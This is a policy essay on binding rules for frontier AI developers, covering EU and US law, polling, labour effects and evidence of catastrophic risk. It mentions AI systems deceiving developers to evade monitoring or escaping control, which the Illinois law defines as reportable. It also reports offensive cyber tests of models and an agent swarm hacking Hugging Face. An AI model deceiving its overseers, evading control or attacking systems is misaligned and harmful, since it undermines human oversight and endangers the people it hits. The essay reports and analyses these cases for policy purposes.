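# The case for mandatory AI regulation

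## What mandatory regulation is and which rules already bind AI developers

Mandatory AI regulation consists of legal duties that AI developers must meet, backed by penalties or a power to stop the activity. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Until recently, these companies decided for themselves how to test a model, what to tell the public about it and when to release it. Some asked for regulation early, including OpenAI, which openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

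By December 2026 the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) had passed laws aimed at frontier developers, but the US Congress had not. Some people want to halt frontier development, some want stronger binding rules, some prefer light or sector-by-sector rules, and others think company promises and existing law are enough.

### Forms of regulation, from weakest to strongest

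"Regulation" covers requirements that range from light to strict, and people who disagree about it often have different requirements in mind. The lightest is disclosure. The developer must publish something, usually its safety framework, in which it states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Incident reporting is more demanding, because the developer must tell a public authority by a deadline that something has gone wrong. A law that imposes only these two duties is a transparency law, and it sets no safety standard that a model has to meet.

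Testing requirements affect how developers build their models. Some rules let the company run the tests, and others call for a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safety practice. Industry has fought mandatory third-party evaluation wherever it has been proposed. CSIS reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the European working group on technical risk mitigation, argues in response that companies should not "grade their own homework".

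Blocking power is the legal authority of a public body to delay, stop or reverse the release or use of a model. Without it, a developer can release a model despite an alarming test result. Under a licensing system, developers need the public body's permission before release, as with new medicines. A recall power lets the body withdraw a model that has already been released.

Prohibition ranks highest because no test result or permit makes the banned thing lawful. The EU already bans AI systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways or unfairly score them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The ranking is by how much choice a rule takes from the developer over the thing it covers, not by how much it covers. A ban on social scoring barely affects a frontier company, while a licence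 requirement for every new model, which ranks lower, could govern its whole business.

Liability, which is separate from this ladder, makes a developer pay for harm it has caused, usually after a victim sues and wins. It does not require any particular test or report beforehand. A company that expects to pay may take care in advance, so liability can deter harm as well as compensate for it, but only to the extent that victims can prove their case and the company can afford the damages.

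A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to make or keep. The best-known example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading AI companies signed in Seoul in May 2024. A legislature can turn such promises into legal duties by ordering a company to write them down and fining it for breaking them, and the American state laws rely heavily on this method.

### The argument as a chain of five claims

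The case for binding rules on AI developers has five working parts:

1. AI reaches almost everyone, including people who never chose to use it.
2. It could cause catastrophic harm: mass deaths, economic damage no company could repay, or worse.
3. Developers' own incentives do not fully cover that harm, because much of the cost would fall on outsiders.
4. Voluntary measures do not close the gap.
5. Binding rules would close enough of it to be worth their cost.

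Rejecting one of the five claims does not necessarily defeat the whole case for regulation. Someone who finds talk of catastrophe far-fetched can still accept the other four claims about fraud, discrimination or faulty products, which support consumer protection and sector rules, though hardly special treatment of frontier models. Someone else may think wide reach is irrelevant because a single user with an engineered virus is enough. That objection leaves the argument from catastrophe intact. Even a person who trusts the companies' incentives might want a disclosure rule so that others could check whether the trust is deserved.

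The fifth claim differs in that the case for regulation can't do without it, because no rule is worth having if its burdens outweigh its benefits. But it has to be judged one rule at a time. A duty to report incidents imposes a light burden and needs only modest support from the earlier claims. Licensing is expensive, could delay useful products and is hard to defend without a serious risk of catastrophe. Someone can therefore consistently accept the full argument for mandatory reporting and reject it for licensing, which is roughly the position American state legislatures have taken.

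### The European Union

The EU AI Act, in force since 2024, goes further than any other law now binding frontier developers. It sorts general-purpose models into two tiers using compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which a rule applies. CSIS puts the lower threshold at 10²³ arithmetic operations and the upper at 10²⁵. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can also designate a smaller model for the upper tier.

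Providers in both tiers must prepare technical documentation, information for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Providers in the upper tier must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A company must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing an upper-tier model.

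The Act states these duties broadly and leaves the detail to a Code of Practice, which companies may sign or decline. The duties still bind companies that decline. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed. The Code's reporting deadlines range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Code also calls for outside evaluation unless the new model resembles one already considered safe or the provider cannot find qualified experts.

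Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act's duties have applied to models placed on the market from that date, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office may now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require corrective measures. In serious cases it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

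The EU AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get a permit before release, but it gives the EU a form of power to block models once they are released.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, amended the EU AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the Act's main requirements for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. It did not change the timetable for the duties on general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the changes.

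It is uncertain how strictly the Office will enforce the rules. It says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in effect structured conversations with the company, and Wilson Sonsini expects it to use its formal powers if those fail. Staffing may limit enforcement more than this preference does. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the organisation Pour Demain that found the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

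### California's veto and the three state laws

American law on frontier AI began with a bill that never took effect, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and operators of large computing clusters to know who their customers were. It would also have placed duties on auditors. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

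Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the industry association CCIA, says he objected that the bill was too broadly written and not properly based on risk.

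Newsom also commissioned a study. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took no position on any particular bill and proposed an ethos of "trust but verify", in which companies design their own precautions and the public has the means to check them. SB 53, also by Wiener, took this approach, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. His signature fits poorly with his veto of SB 1047, because SB 53 keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and adds a revenue test for its heavier duties, so it is no better at covering a small dangerous model. It seems more likely that he signed because SB 53 demands much less of developers.

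New York took a similar path within a single bill. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and that version would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). IAPP's *The New Frontier* recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition of amendments, which became law in March 2026 and brought it into line with California's. In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which follows the same template and adds an outside audit.

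The table draws on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). "Large" developers are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
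| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Public report on each new model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Report of a critical incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
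| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, large developers |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In December 2026, then, only California's law is in operation.

These laws may cover few companies. Using outside estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, from xAI and OpenAI. It counted around fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, which the EU's upper tier would include. The true figure could well be higher, because the Illinois statute also counts computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

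All three laws center on the same idea of catastrophic risk. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes ordinary harms such as bias or bad medical advice, however common they are.

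Developers must report some incidents even if no one has been hurt. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of the risks from models they use internally, including models they haven't released to the public.

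A large developer in Illinois must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and faces a penalty for departing from it. The company still chooses what the framework contains. It has to describe how it sets danger thresholds, for example, but the statute doesn't specify any, and the company may revise the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A careful developer therefore binds itself more tightly than a careless one. The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk helps somewhat, since a company cannot lawfully advertise precautions it does not take.

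The audit has the same limit. Auditors assess whether the company substantially complied with the law's requirements, including its own framework, but the statute does not require them to judge whether the model is safe enough to release. They may hold no financial interest in the developer, their pay may not depend on the result, and they get access to unredacted material. Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first, because financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

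The penalties look small compared with Europe's. A company with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €300 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. Publicity and the legal risk of having made a false statement probably deter a company of that size more than the fine does. Only the state attorney general can bring a case, and the act gives injured people no new right to sue, although it leaves their existing rights unchanged.

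Supporters of this design see it as a way to learn. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave society exposed. It calls SB 53 a first step whose main value is the evidence it will produce. The free-market American Enterprise Institute has also published support for this approach. In its report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compares the three states and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

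### The missing federal standard

No US federal statute sets a safety standard for frontier models, though existing federal law, including the criminal law on breaking into computers, still applies to AI companies and users. When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he complained that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. Federal bills exist, including one, described by the Institute for Law & AI, that would combine transparency duties with outside audits. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill would also have to get past a president who favours light regulation.

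The administration has put much of its effort into preemption, which means using a national law to override state laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would displace them. Illinois's act provides for a federal rule that leaves state laws in place. It lets a developer comply by following the federal rule instead, if the state finds that rule substantially equivalent.

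Events in the spring of 2026 moved the White House some way towards oversight. In April Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then described a possible order under which such models would go through a process and be released to the public only once "proven safe". Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House abruptly postponed a draft order in late May and that President Trump signed a nearly identical one on 2 June.

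The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies must also design a framework through which a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the model goes to those partners. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

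The order calls the framework voluntary and states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. A president can direct federal agencies by order, but imposing a new duty on private companies generally also takes an act of Congress, and Congress has passed none on the release of AI models. A developer can therefore stay out without breaking any law, and one that takes part and gets a worrying assessment may still release its model under this order. The review covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The testing agreements between the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and five leading developers are also voluntary, as is the White House accord of September 2026.

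The federal government can still sometimes block access to a model. According to CSIS, on 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the government issued an export control directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. Export controls govern who may receive a technology. They don't set a general safety standard for developers or protect Americans who continue to use the model.

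## How widely AI reaches and why reach is an argument for rules

It is easy to show with figures that AI reaches almost everyone. Getting from there to a legal duty takes more work.

Economists call an invention that spreads this widely a general-purpose technology, a term that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced in the 1990s. Many industries can use such a technology, it keeps improving for a long time, and its users build further inventions on it. Electricity is the usual example. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings around the motors, which took decades. Nobody in 1890 could have listed all of electricity's later uses. AI seems to be following the same course. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes AI moving from producing information to carrying out tasks in research, industry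 and public services.

### How far AI has spread

More than a billion people use AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a July 2026 survey of 5,154 people, found that 72 percent of U.S. adults have used a major AI tool and 27 percent use one daily. The sample came from a nonrandom online panel, but the 72 percent figure is probably about right. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that 27 percent had never used AI tools.

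AI use at work grew quickly during 2025. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of people using AI daily in their jobs rose from 15 percent in April to 23 percent in November, while the share who never used it at work fell from 58 to 45 percent. These figures are a year old and probably understate current use.

It is harder to measure how much of people's work AI could affect. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate. They counted a task as "exposed" if a language model, or software built on one, could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality. They estimated that about 80 percent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19 percent at least half. The true share is probably higher now, because the estimate predates models that can work through long tasks on their own. Exposure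 means that AI could help with a task, not that an employer has adopted it or that anyone has lost a job.

### What has happened to young workers

The most closely watched evidence on jobs concerns people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of less-exposed workers of the same age, compared with a gap of about 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

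The 19 percent is the difference between two groups' employment trends, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs to AI. Employers mostly hired fewer people rather than dismissing existing staff. The gap shrinks once the researchers account for education, and part of it opened before generative AI was widely used. Iscenko and Millet (2026), criticising an earlier version of the study, argue that the pattern is probably not an early warning about AI. But other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

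Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

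The Canadian result is evidence against AI causing the whole decline, since AI should not reduce hiring in jobs it barely touches. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect. A weak market for beginners could be lowering hiring everywhere while AI lowers it further in some occupations, and the French comparison measures that further fall.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment instead, using a large US government household survey. The rate among recent graduates did not spike in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either. This result and Stanford's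 could both be right, because a graduate who fails to find a programming job and works in a shop counts as employed but is missing from the payroll of an occupation exposed to AI.

AI has probably made it somewhat harder for young people to enter certain occupations, though nobody has yet established by how much. Even if the largest estimate is right, this effect is a poor reason to regulate frontier models, because safety tests and incident reports would not reduce it. Job training, taxes and benefits are more obvious responses.

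### Effects that people did not choose

AI's wide reach might justify a law when people cannot choose whether it is used on them. For example, a job applicant cannot opt out of an employer's screening software, though a customer who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it. Reach alone cannot justify a law, since spreadsheets reached most offices without a law specific to them.

In criminal sentencing, for example, some American courts consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that defendants cannot inspect the program or contest the data it uses. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as other defendants. Rost judges such arrangements partly by "non-domination", the principle that nobody should hold unchecked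 power to interfere in other people's lives. This requires giving the people affected a practical way to challenge a decision and get it overturned.

However, market economies routinely impose losses that people didn't choose. The law usually lets a new supermarket drive the grocer next door out of business, but it doesn't let the supermarket poison the grocer's well. Young workers who face more competition from software are closer to the first case, and defendants who cannot challenge a faulty score are closer to the second. A lack of choice therefore supports a rule mainly when the effect is also a wrong or a physical injury. A catastrophe caused by AI would be the extreme example, since its victims might never have used the technology.

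### One fault in many places

Wide use of the same model also changes how failures are distributed. Suppose 10,000 offices each run their own system, and each system has a 1 percent chance of failing badly in a given year. About 100 will fail each year, nearly always between 70 and 130. Now suppose all 10,000 rely on one model with a 1 percent chance each year of a fault that affects every user. The average is still 100 failures a year, but in 99 years out of 100 no office fails, and in the other year they all fail at once.

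The wide reach of a shared AI model need not raise the expected loss if each failure does the same damage. But failures that happen at the same time usually do more damage each, because hospitals, insurers and repair crews rely on most places working when a few are not. A long period without failures is also weak evidence that the shared model is safe.

A test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, run before the November 2026 midterm elections, shows how widely ordinary errors can spread. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in October, 14 percent of the chatbots' answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the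 test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web interface.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 12 percent of adults had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote, according to AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation. If each of them asked one question and AI answered wrongly at the test's average rate, about 17 in every 1,000 adults would get a wrong answer, or 12 in every 1,000 at ChatGPT's rate. Nationally, that is roughly three to five million people. This is only a rough guide, because voters' questions may be easier or harder than the test's, and some people will have checked the answer elsewhere.

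The large differences between chatbots suggest that they did not all share one fault, so competition gives some protection. Centralisation also helps, because a correction to one model reaches all its users. Microsoft said it has since improved Copilot's election answers. But a developer can correct only the faults it knows about, and a hospital or election office that sees one odd answer may miss a pattern that a central body would notice. This is a good argument for compulsory incident reporting. The World Internet Conference reviewed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

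### Private decisions with public consequences

A few companies now make decisions that would normally fall to public bodies. One example is a December 2026 dispute over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments, messages and state secrets private. OpenAI and Anthropic had used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography and had told the US government about them. The National Security Agency (NSA) then asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

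The companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

The companies may well have acted responsibly, but they chose what to tell the government, who else could see the findings and whether the work would continue. The matter affects anyone with a bank account, and the public has only the companies' word that there is no immediate threat.

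The NSA isn't clearly a better choice to decide, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them and so has its own reasons to want a weakness kept quiet. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If Goldwasser is right, a pause would mostly delay the people trying to repair the damage. The dispute supports a rule about who must be told of such a discovery and who answers for the decision, but it gives much less support to a power to stop the research.

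### The argument from democratic legitimacy

The cryptography dispute is one instance of a broader argument that people should have some say, through institutions they can vote out, in decisions that could seriously change their lives. Frontier developers make such decisions when they choose what to build and what counts as safe enough to release. Customers can influence a company by leaving, but people who aren't customers cannot, and a voluntary commitment gives them no standing to complain. On this view, binding rules would be worth having even if the companies were wise, because the public would otherwise still have no say in these decisions.

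Under Rost's practical test for accountability, outsiders must be able to see what a company does, a competent body must be able to make the company justify it, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's system for medical devices as strong on all three. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a database of injuries and malfunctions, and can order recalls. These are one researcher's ratings, but the system clearly differs from what happened in the cryptography dispute, where the government learned of the findings from the companies and responded with a request.

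One objection is that companies have always made decisions with wide effects, such as where to build factories or what to charge for a drug, and democracies do not vote on each one. Another is that elected politicians have already considered the matter. Congress has so far declined to legislate, and an elected president chose a voluntary framework, which can itself be seen as a democratic decision.

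The second objection is stronger, and it shows that the legitimacy argument settles little. A legislature that held hearings and deliberately chose light rules would satisfy the argument as well as one that chose licensing. The argument also assumes that legislators act for the public, which Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, doubts. He complains that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). If Massie is right, a new statute could simply turn the companies' preferences into law.

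### What the polls show

Supporters of regulation often argue that the public agrees with them, and on the broad question it does. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent of respondents favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent were opposed. This is better evidence than the poll's more widely quoted figure, the 91 percent who think it important to establish "guardrails", because that question included no trade-off and "guardrails" could mean anything from a warning label to a ban. Seventy-four percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

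The AP-NORC poll, conducted the same week, found that 64 percent of adults think AI is developing too fast, with the share at 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation.

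Some of these results hold up when the wording changes. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which people could answer "not sure", and 16 percent did. Still, 63 percent said "too quickly". Another 19 percent were content with the pace, compared with 27 percent in the AP-NORC poll, so some of the people who seemed content in that poll may have been unsure.

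Other results depend heavily on what the pollster asks:

- **Priorities.** Quinnipiac found 81 percent putting safety before innovation, but also 69 percent agreeing that it is important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that it is unclear how people rank the two.
- **Stopping or slowing.** Given four options, 30 percent told Quinnipiac that companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent preferred to slow down. A headline that combines the two groups hides a serious disagreement about policy.
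- **Who should regulate.** In a December 2025 poll by Fox News, 28 percent of voters chose the technology industry itself, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center offered only federal or state government, 52 percent chose federal.
- **Attractive phrases.** AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86 percent of likely voters want a "guaranteed off switch" for the most powerful systems. Few people would turn down a guarantee, and the phrase leaves open whether anyone can build one.

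People also know less about AI than they think. Rutgers asked its respondents whether twelve statements about AI were accurate, and on average they got 48 percent right, about what they would get by guessing. Daily users scored 49 percent, though 82 percent of them said they understood the basics. This is a reason not to set compute thresholds or audit methods by poll, but people can still say how much risk they are willing to bear, which depends on values as much as expertise.

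The polls make it hard to claim that the public opposes binding rules. Respondents' support for independent safety standards even goes beyond the three state laws, which set none. But a majority can be wrong about what a rule would achieve, and few of the poll questions included its drawbacks.

### Rules for sectors or rules for models

AI's breadth can also count against regulating the models themselves. One objection is that if AI is as general as electricity, lawmakers should regulate what people do with it, through the bodies that already oversee medicine, finance and hiring. Britain chose this approach, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how successive governments told existing regulators to handle AI at the point of use. A 2022 policy paper stated the principle as "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself".

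This approach makes sense because how much error is acceptable depends on the use, and the same model can summarise a novel or suggest a drug dose. A medical regulator knows how much harm a missed tumour can do and can demand evidence about that task. By early 2025 the Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Specialist regulators are also well suited to dealing with discrimination in lending or hiring, because they can examine a decision whatever software produced it. A law on frontier models would not cover COMPAS, a simple statistical program that Rost says is only marginally better than untrained volunteers at predicting who will reoffend.

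Sector rules work less well for harms that fall outside any sector. Rules for medical devices and lenders don't cover a general chatbot that gives the wrong voting deadline. A financial or health regulator would not have been watching in July 2026 when, as Claims Journal reports, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some dangers also arise before a product exists, for instance when a developer uses an unreleased model internally, and rules that apply at the point of use come too late to address them.

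A shared fault is also a problem for sector regulators. A hospital can stop using a faulty model, but it usually cannot retrain it, and the hospital's regulator may have no authority over the company that can. Ten regulators might each investigate the same defect and reach different conclusions. The British government listed inconsistent rules and overlapping mandates among the drawbacks of its own approach. Ritchie and colleagues write that the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 heightened concern that this approach might not be enough.

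Countries regulate both electrical appliances and the grid, so the comparison with electricity doesn't really favour sector rules alone. The same division would work for AI. Rules for models make most sense for dangerous capabilities and for faults that only the developer can find or repair, while the medical regulator should still set the acceptable error rate for a cancer scan. Applying model rules to every ordinary misuse would burden developers with risks they cannot see, because they often do not know what a customer is building. Ritchie and colleagues recommend a similar mix for Britain, with a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development and updated laws on discrimination, copyright and AI agents.

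## The evidence that AI could cause catastrophic harm

A rule aimed at frontier models themselves is easiest to defend if those models could contribute to a catastrophe. Most proposals name four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research automated fast enough to worsen the other three. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe in any of these ways, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of capability tests, trials with volunteers, a serious incident and surveys of opinion.

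### Cyberattack

An intruder in a company's network can steal data or lock the machines. This becomes a catastrophe only if it hits many organisations at once, or something many people depend on, such as a power grid. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. That is ten times the sum the American state laws use to define a catastrophe. Attacks on this scale are rare partly because few people have the skills to carry them out, and AI could give many more people that ability.

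The best measurement of this ability so far is in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. Zero Energy is a simulated network that a model must break into without human help. It imitates the office systems of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for models to find.

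| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model that succeeded 78 percent of the time would succeed in all twelve only about one time in twenty. The true success rate under these conditions is therefore probably high.

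Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse to help with hacking. Automated security controls were running, but no staff were watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access than AISI intended, so they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, though without any passwords. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. The small size could have made the attack easier or harder, because there was less to search but also fewer ways in.

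The lack of security staff is probably the test's most important limitation. A security team would have plenty of time to notice an intruder in fifteen hours, but the test cannot show whether it would. However, each attempt costs only $168, so a failure would hardly matter to an attacker, who could make nearly 600 attempts for $100,000.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models, also found a large jump. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hard challenges on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its safety framework. It gives this rating to models that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

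Safeguards reduce the danger from the public version but don't eliminate it. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, and a determined attacker can try many times, although OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky.

Safeguards are much less effective in open-weight models, because users can remove them. In 2025 the cyber abilities of these models were six to ten months behind the frontier, and AISI found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the gap had since narrowed. AISI warned that this finding might not hold for the latest jumps in frontier models. If open-weight developers keep up, anyone will be able to run something like Astra without safeguards within about a year.

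So far, real attacks have not increased to match. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" within months, though experts still had not seen one (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The evidence fits two explanations. Defenders may be finding the flaws first, or attackers may not yet have the best models, since Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their strongest cyber tools.

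AI can now break into a carefully built office network that nobody is guarding. The claim that it could shut down a power grid for weeks is still an inference, because industrial equipment works differently from an office network and the grid's operators would be trying to restore service.

### Biological weapons

A contagious virus could kill far more people than a cyberattack, because it keeps spreading after the attacker stops. Very few people have both the desire and the skill to make one. AI could teach beginners the skill, or help trained biologists cause more harm than they could alone.

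According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, concern grew in early 2025, when OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But answering questions is different from doing laboratory work, so researchers began to test what beginners could do with AI's help.

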